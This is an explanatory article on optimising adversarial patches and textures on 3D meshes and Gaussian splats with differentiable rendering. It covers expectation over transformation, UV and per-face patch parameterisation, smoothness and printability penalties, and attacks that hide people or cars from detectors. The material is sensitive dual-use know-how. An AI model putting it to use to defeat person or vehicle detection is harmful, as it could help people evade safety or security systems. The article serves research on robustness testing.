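# Adversarial patches on 3D objects: how differentiable rendering optimises them and how well they fool image classifiers

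## What is an adversarial patch, and what changes when it sits on a 3D object?

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that makes an image-recognition network give a wrong answer when the pattern appears in the picture. For example, a person sees a banana beside a gaudy sticker, but the network labels the image as a toaster. In most research, the patch is a flat picture pasted into photographs. In a smaller body of work, researchers put the pattern on the surface of a 3D computer model, render images of the model from many angles, and adjust the surface colours until the network misclassifies most of those images.

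The networks under attack are either classifiers or detectors. A classifier gives a whole image one label from a fixed list. A detector draws boxes around the objects in an image and gives each box a label and a confidence. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a catalogue of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) rate detectors as the harder target because the attacker has to defeat the labels in many boxes of different sizes at once. A result on one kind of network therefore may not hold for the other.

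### Adversarial examples

A patch is one kind of adversarial example, which Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, define as an input that someone designs to make a model err, even though the input still looks valid to a human. In the classic recipe the attacker starts from an ordinary photograph $x$ and a wrong label $\hat{y}$, and searches for a nearby image $\hat{x}$ that solves

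$$\max_{\hat{x}} \; \log P(\hat{y} \mid \hat{x}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\hat{x} - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

Here $P(\hat{y} \mid \hat{x})$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to the wrong label, and the constraint means that no colour value in any pixel may change by more than $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough, nobody notices the change. A neural network is a chain of differentiable operations, so the attacker can use gradients to compute, for every pixel, whether brightening it slightly would raise or lower the log-probability of $\hat{y}$. The attacker changes each pixel a little in the direction that raises this log-probability, recomputes the gradients, and repeats.

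A targeted attack aims at one chosen wrong label, while an untargeted attack accepts any wrong answer. The difference matters a lot when interpreting success rates. ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs used in much of this research, contains both Siberian huskies and Alaskan malamutes. An untargeted attack succeeds if it makes the classifier mistake one breed for the other, but Wiyatno and colleagues point out that this is easy to do and fairly harmless.

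Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the network's weights and can compute gradients directly, while a black-box attacker can at most submit images and see the network's outputs. Vassilev and colleagues call the white-box assumption very strong and say that researchers adopt it mainly to test a system against the worst case. An attacker without the target's weights can also build the pattern using other networks and hope that it works on the target. Optimising colours on a 3D surface with gradients requires white-box access to some network, but not necessarily to the target.

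### The flat patch of 2017

In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) replaced one part of the image instead of changing every pixel slightly. They did not try to hide the change, reasoning that many systems run without a human checking every input and that people who do notice the pattern may take it for art.

They wrote the pasting step as an operator, $A(p, x, l, t)$. It takes a patch $p$, an image $x$, a location $l$ and a transformation $t$, such as a rotation or a change of size. It applies the transformation to the patch and then lays the result over the image at the location. A mask sets the outline, so the patch can have any shape. The patch they looked for is

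$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_{p} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim X,\; t \sim T,\; l \sim L} \big[ \log \Pr(\hat{y} \mid A(p, x, l, t)) \big]$$

where $X$ is a set of training photographs, $T$ a distribution over transformations and $L$ a distribution over locations. In words: find the colours that give the target label the highest log-probability on average, when the photograph, the position, the angle and the size all vary at random. The average over photographs makes the patch universal, meaning that it works in scenes the attacker has never encountered. Earlier attacks mostly produced a change that suited one image only.

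The logarithm in this formula also gives a placement where the target label has a probability of 0.1% about ten times the penalty of one where it has 50%. The optimiser therefore gains more from improving its worst placements than its good ones, which is roughly what an attacker wants if they cannot choose where the sticker will end up in the frame.

Brown and colleagues tested the idea on five ImageNet classifiers: Inception-v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19. They compared four things:

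- one patch that they trained jointly on all five networks and scored by its average success across the five;
- a patch that they trained and tested on a single network;
- a black-box patch that they trained on four of the networks and tested on the fifth;
- an ordinary photograph of a toaster, as a control.

For each patch size, they pasted the patch at random places into 400 randomly chosen test images and counted a success when the classifier gave the target label. The control, a photograph of a toaster, produced that label less often than the optimised patch did. This rules out the explanation that the classifier names a toaster only because one is in the picture.

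They believe this happens because ImageNet-style training allows one correct label per image even when the image contains several items, so the network learns to find the most salient item, and the patch is more salient than any natural object. They did not test this explanation separately. Based on it, they expected a detector to give a toaster patch its own box with the label "toaster" without affecting the other boxes.

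Because the patch is meant to work across many images and positions, it has to be much larger than an attack that is tailored to one image and one position and can cause any wrong label. In one such attack, changing a single pixel of a 32-by-32-pixel picture was enough to fool a network on most images. The patch kept much of its power when it was disguised by pulling its colours towards a tie-dye pattern during training and cutting it into the shape of a peace sign.

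The famous demonstration used a printed sticker. The researchers photographed a table with a banana and a notebook on it, and VGG16 labelled the photograph "banana" with 97% confidence. When they laid the sticker on the table, the label became "toaster" with 99% confidence. They show this for one scene and in a video, using a network on which they had trained the patch, and give no success rate over a larger set of photographs of the printed sticker. The patch also had some effect on a third-party phone app that they had not trained it against, but only when it filled a significant part of the image. They suggest that a possible reason for this weaker result is that they had not allowed for the colours a printer can produce.

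The patch tolerates a limited range of views. The printable version of the sticker comes with advice to keep it within 20 degrees of upright for best results, although the paper's introduction describes an attack that needs no prior knowledge of the camera angle.

*The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), a paper on defences, counts printed patches among the stealthiest and most realistic attacks known. It also wrongly says that the 2017 work fooled object detectors, when all of the experiments there used classifiers.

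### Averaging over views

The averaging in the patch objective comes from expectation over transformation (EOT). *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) introduced EOT because adversarial images from the classic recipe often stopped working after minor changes, such as a slight shift of viewpoint, different light or camera noise. The classic search favours any colour change that helps at one exact alignment of pixels. If the camera moves slightly, each of those changes lands on a different pixel and mixes with its neighbours, and the search does not select for patterns that survive this.

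EOT puts the disturbances inside the search. The attacker chooses a distribution $T$ of transformations. Each transformation $t$ takes the thing that the attacker controls, $x'$, and returns what the classifier actually receives, $t(x')$. The attacker then solves

$$\arg\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T} \big[ \log P(\hat{y} \mid t(x')) - \lambda \, d(t(x'), t(x)) \big]$$

The first term is the log-probability of the target label, averaged over views. The second term keeps the altered object looking like the original $x$. In it, $d$ measures the visible difference between the two after the transformation, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that difference. The flat patch uses only the first term, because a patch does not have to resemble anything. Its transformation is pasting, and its average also covers random backgrounds.

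The attacker estimates this average by sampling, because there are infinitely many possible views. At each step, the attacker draws a few new random transformations, computes the gradient through each, averages the gradients and adjusts the colours slightly. Over many steps, the optimisation covers a large sample of views, and colour changes that help in only one view tend to cancel out.

In a test on flat images, Athalye and colleagues took 1,000 ImageNet photographs and picked a random target label for each. Their transformations rescaled the image by a factor of 0.9 to 1.4, rotated it by up to 22.5 degrees in either direction, shifted it, slightly lightened or darkened it, and added noise. They then tested each altered image under 1,000 new random transformations from the same distribution. The classifier, Inception-v3, gave the target label 96.4% of the time on average. This was a white-box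 test in simulation, with subtle changes to whole images rather than patches, but it shows that a single pattern can keep fooling a classifier across a range of views.

Any attack that uses EOT may fail on views outside the chosen distribution. The 20-degree advice on the toaster sticker looks like an example, but this is a guess because Brown and colleagues do not report the range of rotations they trained on. A wider distribution also requires a stronger change to the image or object. Athalye and colleagues found that surviving rotation, shifting and rescaling takes a stronger change than surviving rotation alone, and that 3D objects generally need stronger changes than flat images. In the extreme case, no pattern could survive a transformation that replaced every pixel with a random value.

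In the formula, $t$ doesn't have to be a transformation of a flat picture. It can take the colours of an object's surface and return an image of that object from a random angle. The same group used this approach to make a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labelled as a rifle from most viewpoints.

### From a picture to a surface

A mesh describes a shape as a set of points in space, called vertices, and a list of which vertices join to form flat faces, usually triangles. A separate image, the texture, holds the colours. Its colour elements are called texels, like the pixels of an ordinary image. The UV map assigns each point on the surface a position in the texture, much as a sewing pattern matches flat pieces of cloth to places on a jacket. U and V name the texture's axes because X, Y and Z already name the axes of space. Most curved surfaces cannot be flattened without cutting or stretching,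 so the texture usually consists of several separate pieces. *Advances in Neural 3D Mesh Texturing* (Perla, Zhang and Mahdavi-Amiri, 2026) gives a current account of these terms.

The pose is the position and orientation of the object relative to the camera. A renderer turns the mesh, texture, pose and lighting into an image. According to *Modular Primitives for High-Performance Differentiable Rendering* (2020), this consists of working out what is visible in each pixel and what colour it appears. A differentiable renderer also computes the derivative of each pixel with respect to properties of the scene, such as the texel colours, which lets the attacker run the gradient search on a surface.

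The pasting operator skips both of the renderer's problems. Training a flat patch treats a change of viewpoint as shifting, turning or rescaling a picture. Suppose instead that a patch wraps around 120 degrees of a mug's side, and a distant camera faces the middle of the patch. A thin vertical strip at the centre appears at full width, while a strip at either edge, 60 degrees round the curve, appears at half its width because the cosine of 60 degrees is one half. If the mug turns by 45 degrees, one edge comes to within 15 degrees of facing the camera and widens to almost its full width, while the last eighth of the patch at the other end disappears behind the mug. Shifting, turning or rescaling a flat picture can't produce that result, because those operations resize every part of the picture by the same factor and never hide any of it.

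Light adds a second mismatch. A lamp to the left brightens the left side of the mug and leaves the right side dim, so the contrast between two texels depends on which way each one faces. Making the whole patch lighter or darker, which is easy with a flat picture, does not reproduce this effect. On a clothed person, the fabric also bends with the body, and an arm may swing in front of the chest.

A flat sticker on a flat wall is a much milder case. When turned 20 degrees away from the camera, it looks about 6% narrower, which a network may well tolerate. At 60 degrees it looks half as wide but just as tall, a distortion not covered by training only on shifts, in-plane rotations and rescalings. The flat approximation should therefore be good near the front view and get worse towards the sides, sooner on strongly curved objects.

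Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2020) argue in *Can 3D Adversarial Logos Cloak Humans?* that flat patches trained to hide a person from a detector easily lose their strength when the body changes posture or the camera moves around it. Other researchers had trained such patches using simple 2D transformations, such as rotation and rescaling, and the detector did miss a person who held the printed patch. A patch optimised directly against a detector can therefore do more than the toaster patch's inventors expected of theirs. The geometry makes the loss of strength plausible, but only a direct comparison of flat and 3D patches can show how large it is and whether training on a 3D model repairs it.

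Their remedy was to treat the person as a 3D object and confine the pattern to one region of the mesh. They complained that earlier attacks on meshes had let the entire texture and shape change, which is no longer a patch in any useful sense. A 3D patch covers a bounded region of a surface and leaves the rest of the object alone, whereas a whole-surface texture fills the visible part of the object from every angle. A whole-surface texture gives the attacker considerably more area to work with, so its success rate is weak evidence of what a sticker-sized region could do. Most of the evidence on classifiers concerns whole-surface textures or altered shapes, while the main studies of bounded patches on 3D bodies tested attacks on person detectors, in simulation. In face recognition, *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition* (2023) describes a bounded patch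 in the form of a small piece of mesh that an attacker can 3D-print and paste onto a real face.

### What the attacker controls

In a classic adversarial attack, the attacker edits the pixels of an image just before the network processes it. *MeshAdv* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2018) calls this kind of manipulation "not physically realistic". That is hard to dispute for a street camera, because someone who can rewrite the camera's output has already broken into the system and has simpler options than an adversarial pattern.

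An attacker using a patch chooses the colours of a region of an object but never edits the image file. The attacker also doesn't control the camera position, the lighting, the background or how the software crops the picture. Athalye and colleagues observe that in three dimensions there is no simple mapping from the texture, which the attacker controls, to the image that the classifier receives. During the search for a patch, a renderer takes the place of that mapping, and random poses and lights represent the conditions the attacker can't control.

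This assumption is weaker than assuming file access, but the attacker still needs a reasonable 3D model of the object, a white-box network to optimise against, and a good guess at the range of views the camera will have. The last is easy to overlook because it looks like a technical setting in the experiment. If the attacker expects a camera at eye level and the real one hangs from the ceiling, EOT does not protect against the mistake.

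People who evade recognition systems in practice have mostly not used optimised patches. Vassilev and colleagues report that a face-verification service recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool it in the second half of 2020, in which people wore masks or presented deepfakes or pictures and videos of someone else. In another case, researchers went through 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples, which the attackers had made by cropping, masking and blurring, without any optimisation. So far, 3D patches are mainly used to test networks. In these tests, the attacker can change only the red, green and blue values of the texels inside the chosen region, and those values must stay fixed once the object leaves the attacker's hands.

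## How is a patch defined on the surface of a 3D model?

To put a patch on a 3D model, an attacker first chooses a region of the surface and then chooses the numbers that colour it. On a mesh, the region is a set of triangles, $R$. Let $T(s)$ be the object's original colour at a surface point $s$, and let $P_\theta(s)$ be the pattern, which depends on a list of adjustable numbers $\theta$. The patched object then has the colour

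$$T'(s) = \begin{cases} P_\theta(s) & \text{if } s \in R \\ T(s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This formula replaces the flat patch's pasting operator and, unlike that operator, has no terms for the camera or the image. The pattern is part of the object, and the renderer then computes how much of it is visible from a given camera and how distorted it looks.

The attacker usually fixes $R$ by hand, and the gradient search then changes only $\theta$. The colours also have to stay valid. For example, *Beyond the Patch* (2026), which attacks robot-control networks, clips each colour value to the range from 0 to 1 at the end of every update.

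Depending on the study, $\theta$ can be a picture, a list of triangle colours or an ordinary texture. This choice limits how fine the pattern can be and affects whether it can be moved to another object.

### One picture for several bodies

Wang and colleagues wanted a single pattern that would hide different people from a detector. They started with three ready-made 3D models of people and a logo $\mathcal{S}$, a colour image in the shape of a letter such as G or H. On each body, they selected the triangles that fill the letter's outline and cut them out as a separate mesh, $\mathcal{L}$.

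Two maps connect the picture to this piece of mesh. The map $\mathcal{M}_{2D}$ flattens the piece onto the unit square, so that every triangle gets a position in the picture. The map $\mathcal{M}_{3D}$ looks up the colour at that position and puts it on the triangle. Together they form what Wang and colleagues call the logo transformation:

$$\tilde{\mathcal{L}} = \mathcal{M}_{3D}\big(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{M}_{2D}(\mathcal{L})\big)$$

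Here $\tilde{\mathcal{L}}$ is the coloured logo on the body. Suppose the flattening maps the centre of a triangle high on the chest to (0.2, 0.9). That triangle takes its colour from the point 20% of the way across the picture and 90% of the way up. A second body has different triangles, but one of them also maps close to (0.2, 0.9) and takes nearly the same colour.

Wang and colleagues computed the flattening once for each body and then kept it fixed, so only the picture changes during the search. If the optimiser darkens one corner of $\mathcal{S}$, the same corner of the logo darkens on every body in the training set, and the corrections from all of these bodies accumulate in the one picture. The bodies can have completely different meshes, and the logo can be on the front of one and the back of another.

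However, someone has to select the triangles by hand for every new body. Flattening a curved piece also stretches it, and a broad back stretches the picture differently from a narrow chest, so the optimiser has to find colours that work under several distortions. This only partly worked, as the logo trained on two bodies hid the third from the detector in 40% of test images on average.

### One colour per triangle

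*Learning Transferable 3D Adversarial Cloaks for Deep Trained Detectors* (Maesumi, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) avoided the flattening by using bodies that all share one mesh structure. The bodies come from SMPL, a model of the human body learned from thousands of 3D scans. SMPL generates each mesh from 82 numbers, of which 10 set the body's shape and 72 set the positions and orientations of 24 major joints.

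Changing these numbers moves the vertices but doesn't change how many there are or which ones join to form triangles. This fixed pattern of connections is called the mesh's topology. If triangle number 5,000 lies on the breastbone of one SMPL body, it lies on the breastbone of every SMPL body, whether the person is tall, short, standing or running. A patch is therefore a list of triangle numbers with a colour for each. The attacker can copy the list to any other SMPL body without computing a new map, and the pattern bends with the body because it is attached to the body's triangles.

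Maesumi and colleagues selected the triangles by hand in Blender, a 3D modelling program. They put their largest patch on the chest and thighs, where heatmaps of the detectors usually concentrate. A patch's size and shape affected how well it worked. From the front, the largest patch hid the body from the detector Faster R-CNN in 99% of test images, compared with 68% for a patch shaped like the letter G with about half as many triangles.

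They stored the colours in a per-face texture atlas, which gives every triangle its own square grid of colours. They set the grid to $1 \times 1$, so each triangle has one flat colour and the patch looks like a mosaic. Finer grids require interpolating between colours, which they found weakened the gradient on meshes with many triangles.

With one colour per triangle, the pattern can only be as detailed as the mesh. The standard SMPL body has 6,890 vertices. A closed triangle mesh without holes has $2V - 4$ triangles for $V$ vertices, which gives 13,776 for the whole person, including the face and fingers. Maesumi and colleagues found this resolution too low for the patch, so they subdivided every mesh once, which splits the triangles into smaller ones without changing the body's shape. The result has 27,578 vertices and, by the same formula, 55,152 triangles. Another subdivision would have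 added only slightly more detail and made training much longer.

The patch on the chest and thighs has 4,691 triangles, about 8.5% of the body's total but not necessarily 8.5% of its area, because the triangles differ in size. With three colour channels per triangle, the optimiser adjusts 14,073 numbers, about four times as many as it would without the subdivision. The list of triangle indices is valid for every body because all of them were subdivided in the same way.

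The list only works on SMPL meshes, because triangle 5,000 could be on a different part of the body, or on a shoe, in another mesh. Maesumi and colleagues mention other body models as a possible extension. The logo's shared picture takes more manual work but can go on any mesh. The SMPL patch also bends less realistically than a real shirt. Clothes on an SMPL body are just colours on the skin, so the patch follows the chest and hips but never hangs loose or wrinkles.

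### Painting the texture directly

Most 3D models come with a UV map, so the attacker can optimise the texels directly. *AdvSerial* (2026), an attack on pedestrian detectors, puts the pattern on a separate 3D garment. The garment's UV map, generated in Blender, places a flat image of $H \times W$ texels on the cloth, and the dressed figure moves through different poses. This is closer to a printed shirt than colouring the bare skin of an SMPL body model.

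To make a bounded patch this way, the attacker optimises the texels inside an outline and freezes the rest. The number of texels now limits the detail, so a coarse mesh can carry a fine pattern without being subdivided.

Seams are the weak point, because two points a millimetre apart on a jacket can lie at opposite ends of the texture if a seam runs between them. *DirectUV* (2026), a texture-generation method unrelated to attacks, addresses this problem by using positions on the 3D surface, since generators that measure closeness on the UV grid produce less coherent textures across seams. For a patch, any step that treats neighbouring texels as neighbours on the object, such as blurring or smoothing, causes problems at seams. An attacker can keep the patch away from seams or, as in the logo transformation, give the chosen region its own small, unbroken map.

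A texture also fits only the UV map it was made for, because another map puts the same texels in different places on the object. Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2026), who present *ALLUDE*, a software system for testing attacks in simulated scenes, point out that this makes studies hard to compare, because a researcher has to reconcile the renderers and UV maps by hand to evaluate one group's texture in another group's set-up. The vehicle attacks in their overview use a small tile repeated over the car, part of a texture, a complete UV texture, or a triplanar projection, which lays a picture onto the object from three perpendicular directions and so needs no UV map.

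Phute and colleagues also criticise the shortcut of pasting the pattern onto the rendered image instead of the object's surface. Researchers place a plain coloured rectangle in a simulator, render the scene, find the rectangle's corners in the image and paste the pattern between them. An error of a couple of pixels in locating the corners can make the patch look quite different from one frame to the next, which wouldn't happen with a printed patch. The pasted pattern also doesn't respond to the scene's lighting. A pattern in the object's texture has neither problem, because the simulator renders it with the rest of the object.

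### Colouring everything, or changing the shape

If the region $R$ covers the entire object, the result is a whole-surface texture. In *Tex3D* (2026), another attack on robot-control networks, the optimiser adjusts an object's complete texture map without changing its vertices or triangles. This is mathematically the same problem as optimising a patch with a larger $R$, but in practice somebody has to repaint or wrap the whole object. *RenderBender* (Hull, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 28 works on attacks with differentiable rendering, notes that covering large surfaces is costly and mentions a "sticker mode" that confines the pattern to a small area, such as one car door.

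An attacker can also move the vertices while keeping the colours unchanged. The brightness of a triangle depends on the direction it faces, so even shallow dents and bumps change the image. Each vertex has three coordinates, and moving one vertex tilts all the triangles that meet there. Too much movement can make the surface pass through itself or produce a mesh that no machine can build. Attacks on shape therefore add penalties that keep the mesh smooth and close to the original. Making the altered object requires a 3D printer rather than printed stickers. In the survey, 15 works change textures and 7 change geometry.

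Some attacks store a colour at every vertex and optimise these colours. The level of detail then depends on the mesh, as it does for the cloak. The cloak's colours are stored in the per-face atlas, which involves no unwrapping, although Hull and colleagues describe the cloak as using UV maps.

### Keeping the pattern smooth

If the optimiser only has to fool the network, it tends to produce something like coloured noise, with very different colours side by side. Such fine detail looks different as soon as the camera moves or steps back. Most attacks therefore add a total variation loss, which penalises colour differences between neighbours. For an image $r$ with the value $r_{i,j}$ in row $i$ and column $j$, it is

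$$\mathrm{TV}(r) = \sum_{i,j} |r_{i+1,j} - r_{i,j}| + |r_{i,j+1} - r_{i,j}|$$

Each pixel is compared with the one below it and the one to its right. The survey gives a variant that squares the two differences, adds them and takes the square root, which treats diagonal edges slightly differently.

Wang and colleagues computed this sum on the rendered image of the logo rather than on the logo picture, so the penalty depends on the view. If the camera moves away, the logo covers fewer pixels and the sum includes fewer differences, although nothing on the body has changed.

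A list of coloured triangles has no rows or columns, so Maesumi and colleagues used a form that works on the mesh itself:

$$\mathrm{TV}(L) = \sum_{e} |e| \cdot |C(\Delta_1) - C(\Delta_2)|$$

The sum runs over all edges $e$ inside the patch. Here $|e|$ is the length of the edge, $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ are the two triangles that share it, and $C$ gives a triangle's colour as red, green and blue values.

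For example, a patch could consist of only two triangles that share an edge 2 cm long. One has the colour (0.8, 0.3, 0.2) and the other (0.3, 0.3, 0.2). They differ only in red, by 0.5, so the penalty is $2 \times 0.5 = 1.0$. The other four edges lie on the outline of the patch and add nothing, so the penalty doesn't limit how strongly the patch can contrast with the clothing around it.

Multiplying by the edge length $|e|$ keeps the penalty from depending on how finely the mesh is divided. Suppose each of the two triangles is split into four smaller ones of the same colour. The shared edge becomes two edges of 1 cm, each of which contributes $1 \times 0.5$. The new edges inside each old triangle contribute nothing because they have the same colour on both sides, so the total is still 1.0. Without the factor $|e|$, the penalty would have doubled even though the pattern is the same. This matters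 for the cloak because its meshes were subdivided.

Total variation loss discourages colours that change back and forth between neighbouring triangles, but it allows large areas of colour with sharp edges. Suppose a row of four triangles has three shared edges, each 2 cm long, and the triangles differ only in their red values. If those values are 0.8, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.3, the penalty is 1.0. A gradual fade from 0.8 to 0.3 has the same penalty, but alternating between 0.8 and 0.3 raises it to 3.0.

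In both studies, the optimiser minimises a weighted sum of the detector's confidence (weight 1.0) and the total variation (weight 2.5). One study calculates total variation by adding up pixel differences, while the other weights the differences by length, so the same weights do not guarantee equal smoothing.

Maesumi and colleagues tested how much the penalty matters by training the chest-and-thighs patch with five different weights. They trained with the camera directly in front and tested at angles up to 10 degrees to either side. With a weight of zero, the patch failed completely at the angles it had not trained on. A weight of 2.5 hid the body most often, and a weight of 10 did worse because it removed too much detail. They used only one body for training and one for testing. Training from a single angle probably also exaggerates the penalty's importance, since training from many angles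 already discourages patterns that work at only one.

### Colours that a printer can make

A renderer can display any combination of red, green and blue, but a printer can't reproduce all of them. Some attacks therefore add a non-printability score. Let $P$ be a set of colours that the printer can produce. The score of a colour $\hat{p}$ is the product of its distances to all of them:

$$\mathrm{NPS}(\hat{p}) = \prod_{p \in P} |\hat{p} - p|$$

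If $\hat{p}$ exactly matches a printable colour, one factor is zero, so the score is zero. With two printable colours at distances of 0.1 and 0.6 from $\hat{p}$, the score is 0.06. Moving $\hat{p}$ towards the nearer colour, so that the distances become 0.05 and 0.65, lowers the score to about 0.03. The sum of the scores for all colours in the patch is a penalty that the optimiser can reduce along with the total variation.

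The score comes from a 2016 attack that used printed eyeglass frames to fool face recognition. *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2018), by the same researchers, treats printing on an off-the-shelf printer as one of several requirements that an attacker can build into the search.

At a typical distance of 0.5 from each printable colour, the product of the distances is 0.125 with three colours and about one billionth with 30. The weight of the penalty therefore has to suit the size of the palette. Using only the distance to the nearest printable colour would avoid this problem.

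The objectives for the logo and the cloak contain only the detector's confidence and the smoothness penalty, with no printability score, so some of the colours in their patches may be impossible to print. Both papers leave printing to future work.

### Objects stored as Gaussian splats

3D Gaussian splatting reconstructs a scene from photographs and has become popular because it renders quickly. Unlike the models described so far, it does not give every point on an object a single colour. It stores a scene as a cloud of soft, partly transparent blobs, called splats, rather than as triangles with a texture. Each splat has a position, size, rotation, transparency and colour.

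The colour of a splat can depend on the direction $d$ from which the camera looks at it, which lets the scene reproduce shine and reflections. For each colour channel it is a sum

$$c(d) = \sum_{\ell=0}^{n} \sum_{m=-\ell}^{\ell} k_{\ell m}\, Y_{\ell m}(d)$$

The functions $Y_{\ell m}$ are spherical harmonics, fixed smooth patterns on the sphere of directions that play the same role as sine and cosine waves on a circle. Each splat has its own numbers $k_{\ell m}$. If the order $n$ is 2, there are $1 + 3 + 5 = 9$ per channel and 27 in all. If the order is 0, there is only one per channel, and the splat has the same colour from every direction.

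Hull, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *3D Gaussian Splat Vulnerabilities*, used these numbers for two attacks on detectors. In the first, CLOAK (unrelated to the cloak on SMPL bodies), the attacker tampers with the images used to build the splat scene. Hull and colleagues rendered a car from 210 camera positions. The car looked normal in 110 images, had the texture of a road in 80 images from above, and had the texture of a stop sign in 20 images from behind. They then trained a splat scene on all of them. The resulting car looks normal from most places on the ground, but it shows the stop sign from directly behind and blends into the road from above.

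The detector YOLOv8 found the car in 80 of the 110 normal views and missed it in 78 of the 80 overhead views. These figures alone don't show how much the disguise achieved, because YOLOv8 often misses even an unaltered car from above. In a later test by the same group, YOLOv8 recognised one in only 50 of 160 overhead views.

DAGGER assumes a stronger attacker who has the finished scene file and the detector's weights. The attacker renders the scene, computes the detector's loss and uses its gradient to change the colour coefficients of the splats. Hull and colleagues kept an index of the splats that belong to the target object and blocked the gradient for all the others. This index serves the same purpose as the list of triangles in a mesh patch. They also limited the total change to the coefficients. After 11 steps, Faster R-CNN labelled a car as a person with more than 70% confidence, and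 with other target labels it labelled the car as an elephant or a stop sign. These are individual examples from chosen viewpoints, and Hull and colleagues don't report a success rate over a larger set of views.

*COMPLICITSPLAT* (Hull, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extended CLOAK to more objects and six detectors. It disguised a car as road or grass from above, and a stop sign as a clock or a football from the front. An attack counted as a success if the detector recognised the object in the untampered scene but not in the altered one. Pooling the results of all six detectors gives success rates of 65% for the car as grass, 51% for the car as road, 59% for the stop sign as a clock and 40% for the stop sign as a football. Success varied widely between detectors. The road disguise worked in all 50 of the views that counted for YOLOv8, but in only 14 of 126 for the older YOLOv3.

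In CLOAK and ComplicitSplat, the attacker picks a road texture because it looks like a road, without using a detector's gradient. Both attacks are therefore black-box, and closer to ordinary camouflage than to an optimised patch. Of the three attacks, only DAGGER chooses its colours through a search against a network.

The grass disguise stayed about as effective against most of the detectors when Hull and colleagues removed view-dependent colour by reducing the order to 0, which gave each splat a single colour. This is probably because a person on the street can't see the roof of the car, so its splats can always be the colour of grass.

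Direction matters more for hiding the change from other views. A revised version of the attack adds a term to the training loss that preserves the object's normal appearance outside the chosen viewpoints. In a scene with a horse disguised as a zebra, removing this term made the disguise visible from neighbouring views. The perceptual difference from the original in those views, where 0 means identical, was 0.363 without the term and 0.065 with it.

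Hull and colleagues also carried out what they call a real-world attack. They took two copies of the same model car, one blue and one painted like a road, and scanned both with a phone app. They aligned the two scans on a computer, then used the blue car for the views from the ground and the painted car for the views from above. They trained a splat scene on these images. Faster R-CNN failed to detect the car in 66 of 67 views of the scene, and YOLOv3 failed in 24 of 129.

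They needed two cars because one car can't have both paint jobs. Ordinary ink and paint show nearly the same colour from every side, apart from gloss, so a printed patch can't reproduce a splat that is blue from the street and grey from above. Painting only the roof grey wouldn't reproduce it either, because the roof would be grey from every angle that shows it. The three attacks alter a digital scene and threaten people who train or test a robot on scenes from an untrusted source.

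## How does the loss travel from the rendered image back to the patch?

In the forward pass of each search step, the renderer turns the surface colours into an image, the network turns the image into labels or boxes, and a formula turns that output into the loss, a single number that is low when the attack works. In the backward pass, the computer calculates how the loss would change if each pixel were slightly brighter, and uses this to calculate how it would change if each texel were slightly brighter. The optimiser then adjusts the texels to lower the loss, and the next step starts with a new image.

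In Wang and colleagues' logo attack, the gradient starts in the rendered image and ends at the logo picture, as the body of their paper explains. Their abstract words this loosely, saying that the attack "back-propagates to the 2D image domain". In a later paper on the cloak for SMPL bodies, Maesumi and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, correctly describe the gradient as going back to the texture atlas.

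### From texels to pixels

An ordinary renderer first works out where each vertex lands in the image. According to *GenDR* (2022), a paper on differentiable renderers, this usually takes a series of affine transformations (such as shifts, rotations and changes of scale) followed by the camera's projection. In the second step, called rasterisation, the renderer finds the triangles that cover each pixel and shows the nearest one.

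Suppose the nearest triangle at some pixel belongs to the patch. The renderer expresses the visible point as a weighted average of the triangle's three corners, with weights of, for example, 50%, 30% and 20%. If the UV map places the corners at (0.2, 0.2), (0.6, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.6), the same weights give the texture position (0.32, 0.28). That position usually falls between texels, so the renderer blends the four nearest ones and gives the closest the most weight.

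Other ways of storing colour change only this lookup. The renderer behind the logo attack, described in *Neural 3D Mesh Renderer* (Kato, Ushiku and Harada, 2017), gives each triangle its own small cube of colours and uses the three corner weights as coordinates inside the cube. Wang and colleagues use a 4 × 4 × 4 cube. The cloak has a single colour per triangle, so it needs no blending.

Next comes the light. Xiao and colleagues compute a brightness $s$ for each triangle and multiply the surface colour $t$ by it:

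$$s = a + \sum_k \ell_k \max(d_k \cdot n,\, 0), \qquad c = s \, t$$

Here $a$ is the ambient light, which reaches every surface equally, $\ell_k$ is the strength of lamp $k$, $d_k$ is the direction towards that lamp, and $n$ is the triangle's normal, the direction it faces. With an ambient light of 0.3 and one lamp of strength 0.7 at 60 degrees to the normal, the brightness is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65, so a texel with a red value of 0.8 appears in the image as 0.52. The formula assumes matte surfaces and leaves out shadows and light reflected between surfaces.

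The logo attack probably used even simpler lighting. Wang and colleagues list an ambient light of 1.0 and a "light direction" of 0.0, which seems to mean there was no directional light. If so, every triangle was lit equally, and the optimisation did not include the uneven light that distinguishes a curved surface from a flat picture.

*Accelerating 3D Deep Learning with PyTorch3D* (2020) presents the library that Maesumi and colleagues used for the cloak. The library keeps the rasteriser, which selects the triangles for each pixel, separate from the shader, which computes the colours, so that users can write a new shader without changing the rest.

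Finally, the program lays the rendered object over a background, usually a photograph. Pixels that show only the photograph still affect the network's output, but they carry no gradient to the patch because no texel contributes to them.

### The gradient for one view

If the pose and the light stay fixed, each pixel is a weighted sum of texel values plus a constant. Athalye and colleagues write this as

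$$I = Mx + b$$

where $x$ lists the texel values and $I$ the pixel values. Each row of $M$ holds the weights for one pixel, and $b$ holds whatever doesn't depend on the texture, mainly the background. For an image of 416 × 416 pixels, the size in the cloak experiments, $M$ has 173,056 rows per colour channel. Almost all of its entries are zero, since a pixel that blends four texels has only four weights.

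An ordinary renderer already computes the texture position behind each pixel. Athalye and colleagues modified one to output these positions, built $M$ and $b$ from them, and differentiated $Mx + b$ instead of the renderer itself.

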